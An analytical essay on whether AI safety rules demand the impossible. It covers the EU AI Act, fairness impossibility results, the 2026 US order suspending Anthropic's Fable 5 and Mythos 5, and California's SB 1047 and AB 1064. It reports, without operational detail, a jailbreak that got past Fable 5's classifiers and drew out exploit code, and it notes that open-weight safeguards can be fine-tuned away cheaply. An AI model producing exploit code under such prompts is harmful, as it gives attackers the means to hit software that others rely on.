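# AI safety requirements that cannot be met, and when they amount to bans

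## What it means for a rule to demand the impossible

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and sets technical requirements for high-risk ones, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 15, such a system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour or results by exploiting its weaknesses. No developer knows how to build a model that resists every such attempt. If Article 15 requires complete resistance, nobody can lawfully sell a high-risk system in the EU, although no article of the Act bans high-risk systems. If it requires only a reasonable degree of resistance, developers can comply, but someone has to decide what degree is reasonable.

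The same uncertainty surrounds other rules and proposals on AI. Some would require developers to trace every output to its sources, prove that a system does not deceive its users, or remove every effect of a person's data from a model already trained on it. Supporters regard these as ordinary safety standards for a new industry, while critics say they amount to bans. Deciding who is right about a given rule takes technical evidence about what developers can do and legal evidence about what the rule requires.

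### The systems that the rules cover

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer sets these weights by running the model on many examples, measuring how far each result is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is how a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it more briefly on selected examples to give it particular skills or habits, such as refusing dangerous requests. Because the effects of training are spread across the weights, an engineer cannot simply read them to find where a fact is stored or why the model gave a certain answer. This makes several of the disputed requirements hard to meet.

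Some companies keep a model's weights on their own computers and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, copy and alter these open-weight models. The developer cannot repair a fault in those copies or stop a user from fine-tuning the refusals away. Both types of model are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round their safeguards.

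### Bans, conditions and demands for invention

An unsatisfiable requirement is a legal duty that nobody subject to it can fulfil, or prove they fulfil, with the methods and time available. The definition includes proof because a developer whose product complies but who cannot show this to the regulator may be no better off than one whose product fails. It leaves out consequences because an activity can continue under an unsatisfiable requirement if the fine is small or the requirement is never enforced.

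A de facto ban is a rule that stops an activity in practice, whatever its drafters intended. Calling a rule a "disguised ban" is a more serious charge, because it accuses the drafters of setting a condition that nobody can meet while intending, or knowingly accepting, that the activity will stop. A conditional ban is an open prohibition that ends once stated conditions are met. A technology-forcing rule sets a standard that industry cannot yet meet so that industry will develop the missing method, an approach long used in pollution law.

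A rule is a de facto ban if it has the effect of a ban, which sales and withdrawals can establish. To tell whether it is a disguised ban or a technology-forcing rule, we need to know its purpose, and the evidence for that is in drafts, debates and what the lawmakers knew at the time. A dispute over handguns in California shows how easily people infer purpose from effect. A 2007 state law required certain new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp microscopic identifying marks on each cartridge as they fire, so that police could link a spent cartridge to a gun. Manufacturers replied that the technology was not ready. Smith & Wesson announced in 2014 that it would pull some guns from the California market, and a writer for Reason (2018), a libertarian magazine, remarked that a cynic might think this was the law's real aim. The industry also complained, according to Courthouse News, that the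 standard had shortened the list of pistols that residents could legally buy.

The state's lawyers described a different purpose. They conceded that microstamping was still "emerging", the Star Tribune reported, but said that lawmakers often pass laws to force industries to innovate. *California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature's Authority* (2018), a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, took the same view of the statute. The withdrawals fit both accounts equally well, because manufacturers will leave a market while they have no way to comply, whether the legislature wanted them to innovate or to leave. The withdrawals are evidence of a partial de facto ban, covering pistols that needed the stamp and lacked it. Showing that the law was a disguised ban would take different evidence, as would making the same charge against an AI rule.

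### Six ways a demand can fail

People call a requirement impossible in at least six different situations, and the remedy depends on which of them they mean.

A demand may be mathematically impossible, meaning that its parts contradict one another given facts the developer cannot change. Removing the contradiction requires changing the demand's wording, because no amount of research will help.

More often, nobody has a method for meeting the requirement, though nothing rules one out. Bill Marino, then a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, put the Article 15 duty in this category in a 2024 blog post. After a decade of study, researchers still had no reliable defence against adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to make a model err, and Marino found jailbreaks and data poisoning (the planting of harmful examples in training data) similarly hard to prevent. A claim that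 no method exists can become false with the next discovery, so a critic who makes it has to cite recent work.

Other requirements may be met without anyone being able to prove it. If a rule forbids a certain kind of output, a model may never produce it, but even a million successful tests cannot prove that the next input will not. A milder problem is that some requirements have no agreed measure. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites scholars who think compliance with the AI Act may be difficult or impossible to measure because the field has no accepted benchmarks for concepts such as bias and interpretability. Standards bodies can solve this milder problem by choosing a measure, but that would not prove how a model will respond to untested inputs.

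In a fourth kind of failure, developers could meet the demand, but only at a cost that would make the product unviable. Suppose a rule required a person to approve every step an automated adviser takes. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory system that retrieves documents, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds, faster than any human reviewer. A company could slow such a system to the pace of its staff, but it would then be selling something close to the manual service that the system replaced. Claims of ruinous cost need figures, since an expense that merely lowers profits does not belong in this category.

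Some developers can meet requirements that others cannot. Many companies build their products on another firm's closed model, which they can use over the internet but cannot inspect. The AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for its compliance, and Marino points out that such a provider may have no way to check what the supplier reports about the model or its training data. A firm that trained its own model has the model and the data. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes a similar split under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires employers to obtain an annual bias audit even though the vendors who hold the necessary information may cite trade secrets and decline to take part. Such requirements are not strictly impossible, because some firms can meet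 them, but they may still drive small firms or open-weight models out of a market while the largest companies carry on.

Finally, a method for meeting the rule may be in development but not ready by the deadline. California began applying its microstamping standard in 2013, six years after the legislature passed it, and in 2018 manufacturers were still saying that the technology had not advanced enough. A longer deadline would answer this kind of objection, if the forecast that the method will be ready by then is sound.

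Changing a rule's wording can move it from one of these situations to another. No known method makes an AI system resist all attacks, but the rule could instead require the system to resist the attacks on a specified list 95 times in 100. Engineers have a method for meeting that requirement, or can at least test whether a method meets it.

### A rule that arithmetic forbids

The clearest case of mathematical impossibility comes from research on fairness. Suppose that courts use a score to label defendants as high-risk or low-risk for reoffending, and a regulator sets two conditions, each of which sounds like a minimum requirement of fairness. First, the share of people labelled high-risk who go on to reoffend, called the positive predictive value (PPV), must be the same in every group. Second, the score must have the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR) in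 every group. The FPR is the share of people who do not reoffend but are labelled high-risk, and the FNR is the share of people who do reoffend but are labelled low-risk.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the two conditions conflict whenever groups differ in their base rate, p, the proportion of people in the group who reoffend. The proof needs only counting. In a group of n people, pn reoffend, and the score correctly labels (1 − FNR) × pn of them. Those correct labels make up a share PPV of all the high-risk labels, so the number of false labels must equal the number of correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

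FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the term in p can differ on the right side of the equation, so different base rates force different false positive rates. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
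| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the group with the higher base rate as in the other group. A designer can remove that difference only by creating another. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping the PPV at 0.8 would make the score miss 80 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 20 per cent. Setting both error rates to 0.2 in both groups would lower the PPV in the second group to 0.5, so the same label would mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending in one group and a 50 per cent chance in the other.

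The conflict had already caused a public quarrel over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made the score, answered that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. In the data Chouldechova analysed on 6,150 Florida defendants, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With those rates and equal predictive value, the two groups' error rates had to differ in some way. ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers, but they disagreed about which kind of equality matters.

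*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores expressed as probabilities. It considers three conditions. Scores should match the reoffending rate in each group, so that about 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 reoffend. The average score of those who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who do not. A score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. This holds for any procedure, including a human official's judgement, so better technology cannot remove the conflict unless it predicts perfectly. Allowing a small tolerance helps little, because even nearly satisfying the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

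The impossibility result does not make fairness laws bans. Sharma and Molamohammadi, who apply the result to hiring software, complain that regulators demand fairness without settling which definition counts. They say that the AI Act requires developers to look for bias but names no measure, and that New York City's audits compare the rates at which groups are selected. Rules this loose let a developer choose one definition and meet it. They would become impossible to meet only if a regulator or a court insisted on several incompatible definitions together.

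### Why law objects to impossible commands

In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) lists eight ways to fail to make law, one of which is commanding the impossible. He understood law as the enterprise of guiding people's conduct by rules. A rule can guide only people who can follow it, so a command that nobody can obey fails as law even if a legislature enacted it correctly.

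Fuller allowed that demanding too much can serve a purpose. A good teacher may ask pupils for more than they can do in order to stretch them, and can sincerely praise them for getting part of the way. But when citizens fall short of what the law demands, an official must either punish them for something they could not help, which is unjust, or look away, which teaches everyone that the law will not be enforced as written. Fuller also saw no sharp line between the very difficult and the impossible. A rule that is somewhat too demanding may be harsh and still work as a rule.

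Fuller's objection has less force against most product regulation than it first appears. A developer who cannot meet a safety condition can still obey the law by not releasing the product, so nobody is punished for something they could not avoid. The law can still be criticised as lacking candour, because it is written as a condition when the only way to comply is not to release. But Fuller's dilemma applies in full if the duty is imposed after release. If a legislature orders a company to correct every copy of an open-weight model that strangers have already downloaded, the company can no longer comply by withholding the model.

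Under a legal maxim, the law does not compel the impossible. California has written this maxim into its Civil Code, and the gun industry's trade association relied on it to challenge the state's microstamping law. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2015, saying that concerns about inability to comply were for the legislature. An appeal court then held that the association could present evidence of impossibility and that judges could strike down the provision if the evidence succeeded. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Goodwin Liu wrote that the maxim is "an interpretive canon for construing statutes, not a means for invalidating them", as quoted by Courthouse News. Impossibility may occasionally excuse a failure to comply, where the legislature would have intended an exception.

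The court did not consider whether the requirement was constitutional, and its decision governs only California law. Under the court's reading, though, a developer who proves that an AI rule is impossible to meet might win an exemption from the rule, which would remain in force.

### How much of the EU AI Act rests on unsolved problems

Researchers have argued that the AI Act in particular demands the impossible. Marino and Lane collect publications arguing that compliance depends on solving open problems in computer science, including explaining a model's outputs, keeping humans in effective control, securing models against attack and ensuring the quality of data. Marino's earlier post identifies the parts of the Act that raise some of these problems. Article 14, for instance, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, and Marino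 judged in 2024 that the available tools for explaining models did not work for large language models.

Part of this literature addresses draft wording that never became law. Several of the works that Marino and Lane cite date from 2020 to 2022, before the EU settled the Act's text. Marino calls the requirement for error-free data "arguably-unattainable" and cites papers from 2021 and 2022, but legislators later softened the requirement so that data must be error-free only to the best extent possible.

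Paul and Nandy, who tried to turn the Act's high-risk duties into automatic checks, identify seven places where the Act fits generative AI badly. They also find that some readings overstate its requirements. Article 8 ties compliance to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer of a general-purpose model must provide a summary of the model's training content. Critics sometimes say that the Act requires a record of every item in a training set of trillions of words, a mistake Paul and Nandy admit they made in an earlier version of their paper.

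On this reading, a provider can comply with Article 15 even if its system can still be attacked, and the duty that looked like a ban becomes a dispute over how high to set the pass mark. Paul and Nandy derive theirs from each provider's documented baseline and a minimum based on the state of the art. Their 43 checks reproduced all the findings of a manual expert audit on two commercial systems, which is fair evidence that engineers can turn much of the Act into tests. A regulator might still choose a higher pass mark. Marino asked the bodies that write the Act's technical standards not to set requirements that even the best researchers don't yet know how to meet.

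## How an unmet requirement stops a product

A developer that misses a pass mark may still be able to sell its product, depending on the penalty, who must prove that the product is safe or unsafe, and how strong the proof must be. The outcome also depends on how much time the developer has to comply and which developers the rule covers.

### One violation in ten million conversations

Suppose a law forbids a certain kind of harmful answer, and a company's chatbot gives one such answer in every 10 million conversations. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a year, the company should expect 10 violations a year.

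If the law fines the company $250,000 for each violation, the expected bill is $2.5 million a year, or 2.5 cents a conversation. A large firm can treat that as a running cost. For a start-up with the same traffic and $2 million in revenue, the fines would exceed its revenue and work as a ban.

If the law instead orders the company to withdraw the chatbot after its first violation, the product will last about five weeks on average. If violations are independent, the chance of a year without one is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting the year, the company would have to cut its violation rate about 95-fold, to one in roughly 950 million conversations. Such a law would tend to remove popular products sooner. A rival with the same violation rate but only a million conversations a year would last ten years on average.

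A law could also require only that the company use the best safeguards available and correct the faults it finds. The chatbot would then stay on sale, even though it gave a forbidden answer about ten times a year.

These calculations assume a known violation rate, but nobody knows the rate before release. Suppose the company runs a million test conversations and finds no violation. A chatbot that fails once in 10 million conversations would pass that test about nine times in ten, so the result is weak evidence that the chatbot fails less often than that. With evidence this weak, the chatbot can go on sale if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous, but not if the company has to show that it is safe.

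The amount of testing needed depends on the standard of proof. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is no higher than one in 10 million, the company would need about 30 million test conversations without a violation, and the tests would have to resemble real use, including attempts to make the chatbot misbehave. That is expensive but conceivable. If the law instead forbids release until the company proves that the chatbot will never give a forbidden answer, no amount of testing will be enough, and the chatbot will stay off the market indefinitely, even if it is harmless.

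A company can often meet a requirement in two years that it could not meet in an afternoon. If the deadline is distant, it can keep selling the product while its engineers look for a method, but if the order takes effect at once, it can comply only by withdrawing the product. The effect also depends on how many companies the rule covers. A rule that binds every developer can end an activity, but if it binds only one company, that company's customers may just move to a competitor.

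### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made a demand of one company, Anthropic, and gave it almost no time to comply. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests.

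Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way round those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June.

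Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for all customers worldwide.

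The Commerce Department never published the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Bloomberg's reporters later saw a copy. According to the passages in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

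Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's likely legal basis. The act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China, but never to cut off all foreigners worldwide from a product.

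### Checking passports and stopping jailbreaks

The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company could obey it only by cutting off Americans too. This turned a restriction on foreigners into a de facto ban for everyone. Given several months, Anthropic might have asked customers for identity documents, as banks do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers to consider whether they needed controls of that kind.

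Anthropic complied with the order within five hours by withdrawing the models, and it was free to apply for licences. Some critics therefore overstated the problem. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, called the order "unworkable" and said that Anthropic could comply only by firing its foreign employees.

Officials also wanted the jailbreak addressed, but reports differ on how much they demanded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. These demands are very different because a developer can usually block one known technique but not every possible one.

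Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* responded to the stricter demand by saying that perfect resistance to jailbreaks did not appear possible for any developer. Anthropic argued that recalling every model in which someone found a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is a sound argument against such a rule, because testers find narrow jailbreaks in every model, but it does not show that the government had adopted that rule. An official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. By that reasoning, a jailbreak would justify a recall only if the underlying model was unusually dangerous.

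The way the order ended is better evidence of what the government would accept. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of organisations "and their foreign national employees", according to a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list held more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic could easily check whether a customer was on the list, although it could not check the nationality of millions of users. Fable 5 remained under the original order. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

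The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

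The government thus ended the order while the model still had some risk of jailbreaks, including a small chance that the reported technique would work. Whatever officials asked for in the talks, they did not insist on immunity to jailbreaks. Anthropic may have had to offer more than the classifier. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Neither side has published the terms on which the order ended, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much each of these mattered.

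### The reasons on each side

Officials said they acted because a trusted company had shown them a real weakness in a very capable model and Anthropic would not treat it as urgent. One source who knew the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the fault or paused access. Sacks alleged that Amodei had refused to fix it. Officials may have had another reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their discussions.

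In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, because the law did not require them to.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view after reading Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders routinely ask. The government has published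 no evaluation to compare with Anthropic's.

Four members of the House had already requested the technical evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting it, and asked whether Anthropic had received a chance to remedy the fault, in their letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). With the models off the market, Anthropic bore the burden of proof, and even members of Congress did not know what standard it had to meet.

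Supporters of both sides have claimed more about the officials' intent than the episode shows. Officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down before they sent the letter, so they can hardly have objected when it did. But no public evidence shows that they chose the nationality condition because they knew Anthropic could not meet it. Officials may have used export controls, which apply to foreigners, because these were the fastest legal power available.

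Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

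*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had met their security concerns. They did so after 18 days. This makes it unlikely that they planned to remove Fable 5 permanently, but they may have wanted to make Anthropic or its competitors more cooperative. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new releases.

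### Grading jailbreaks by severity

When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic proposed that developers and governments grade jailbreaks instead of treating each one as a failure. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and its first version scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow.
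- Breadth is the number of different attacks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
- Discoverability is how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the technique would score low for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work. A jailbreak would score high on at least three of the criteria if it unlocked many kinds of attack on the first attempt and anyone could find it online.

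A scale like this could replace an impossible demand for immunity with a requirement that developers can meet, such as fixing severe jailbreaks within a set time. Anthropic has not proposed such a requirement. It has promised to start deploying protective measures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, but its proposal sets no score at which a developer must withdraw a model or a government may order its withdrawal. The company does accept that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

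### SB 1047 and the developers it covered

The June 2026 order named one company, but a rule that applies to a whole class of developers can still be much harder for some of them to meet. Critics said this about California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths from a weapon built with an AI model's help, or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The bill covered only very large models, which by June 2024 meant those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. That was about ten times as much computing as any model had then used.

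Opponents of SB 1047 said that it required developers to prove the impossible. How true this was depends on the version. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis, developers under the March text had to decide before training whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model would have a hazardous capability. They had to allow for changes that others might later make to the model, and to certify their answer under penalty of perjury. This was a very demanding standard for a model that did not yet exist. But a developer that could not meet it could still train the model, as long as it adopted a set of safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained.

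In April the bill's sponsors renamed this determination a "limited duty exemption" (Wiener, Roth and Stern, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce then argued that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they had to test a model to find out whether it qualified for the exemption but could not train it for testing until they knew. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), another staff analysis, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also called the order of steps confusing, and the committee proposed abolishing the exemption. The Chamber was right about the exemption but wrong to conclude that nobody could train a large model, since a developer without the exemption could proceed under the bill's other duties.

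The June version required every covered developer to adopt a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It also changed a duty to "refrain" from releasing a model with such a risk into a plain prohibition. The state's Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. The Assembly committee insisted the bill was neither a licensing scheme nor a ban on large models. Critics still said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that under the bill's text, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

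The Assembly committee favoured the bill but noticed that one duty in it looked close to impossible. The original developer remained responsible for a model's safety even after someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used in the original training. OpenAI had reported that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee wrote of the developer's task that "it is not clear that this is possible", and proposed letting a state agency adjust the computing threshold from 2027.

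In August Wiener weakened the bill further. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, explains the changes. "Reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, replaced "reasonable assurance". The state could fine a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model. A developer can take reasonable care without being certain of the result, so by this stage the claim that the bill demanded impossible proof was wrong. Brookings judged that the new wording probably meant less rigorous safety work and more legal certainty.

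### Whether SB 1047 would have banned open-weight models

The claim that California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would ban open-weight models rested mainly on its shutdown duty. The version that lawmakers passed still required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". If a full shutdown included copies on other people's computers, no developer of an open-weight model could comply. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI.

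The sponsors replied that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and the Assembly committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy". The June wording was less clear. It limited the shutdown of "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, to those the developer controlled, but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings concluded that the text could have caused real confusion. Li's objection therefore had some basis when she made it, but the final amendments applied the limit to both terms, so the objection no longer applied to the bill that reached the governor.

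Even after the amendments, the bill raised a narrower concern about open-weight models. When someone finds a jailbreak in a closed model, the developer can add a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it cannot add one to open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. Brookings notes that a determined user could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If such a model had dangerous capabilities, a jury might well have found that the developer failed to take reasonable care by publishing its weights. The bill could then have effectively banned open release of the most dangerous models while leaving closed versions on the market. Existing negligence law might have had the same effect without the bill.

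Small companies would not have had to meet these duties themselves, because few of them could spend $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. But they could have lost open models they depended on if the large developers had stopped publishing them. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, made this argument in a letter to lawmakers that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes. Meta also complained that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". Courts had applied reasonable care for centuries, but never to a model of this kind.

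A reader commenting on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, feared that the bill would make capable models "essentially illegal" if anyone could jailbreak them, because so much of the world's software is insecure. The August text did not go that far. Calvin explained that a developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and the state would also have had to show a lack of reasonable care. It is harder to predict how strictly a jury would have judged a developer that released a model it knew people could jailbreak.

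Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was being used for something risky. Newsom did not mention open-weight models or say that developers could not comply, so the veto does not support the claim that the bill's requirements were impossible to meet. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful companies, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Because the bill never became law, no developer had to decide whether to keep publishing its weights under those requirements.

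## Rules that a system never produce harmful or false output

A year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislature sent him another AI safety bill that critics called a ban. Assembly Bill 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, dealt with companion chatbots, which talk with users as a friend or partner might. The bill cited two of the lawsuits that several families had filed against chatbot companies over the deaths or injuries of their teenage children.

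### "Not foreseeably capable"

Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an operator could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging the child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating
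- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit exchanges
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of these safeguards

The Attorney General could seek $25,000 for each violation. A child who suffered actual harm could sue for damages, including punitive damages.

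Earlier versions of the bill were broader. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes one that also restricted systems that gave children social scores or assessed their emotions, and that covered any companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in its *Floor Alert on CA AB 1064* (2025) that the attachment language was "impossible to comply with" unless companies denied children all AI services. In September the Senate removed that language and limited the bill to companion chatbots, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025).

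Other cuts made compliance harder to show. *LEAD for Kids Act*, a fact sheet from Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, explains that the original bill included risk assessments and audits before and after release. Bauer-Kahan gave these up largely to save the state money. The remaining bill required a demanding result but gave companies no procedure for showing they had achieved it.

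Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he supported the bill's aims but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He was warning of a de facto ban and did not accuse the bill's supporters of disguising one.

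Bauer-Kahan replied that children could still have used educational tools and other safe, beneficial products under the bill, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*. Common Sense Media responded in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) that the bill required companies to meet "fundamental safety requirements" before offering companion chatbots to minors. Both assume that a company could build a companion chatbot safe enough to qualify, or would at least have other products to offer children.

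### How much the bill would have banned

The bill covered only chatbots that simulated a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Until 2027 it also applied only if the operator actually knew that the user was a child. The industry's broadest claim, that the bill was in effect "a prohibition on any chatbot that could potentially be accessed by children" (CCIA, *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration*, 2025), was therefore wrong.

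General-purpose assistants could still fall under the definition, as CCIA feared. According to the legislature's own analysis, it included the version of ChatGPT in one of the lawsuits. But an operator could have taken such an assistant outside the definition by switching off its memory between sessions for young users. This ordinary software change is far easier than guaranteeing that a language model will never ask about a child's feelings. Children would have lost some useful features, such as a tutor that remembered their worries about school, but they could have kept a chatbot.

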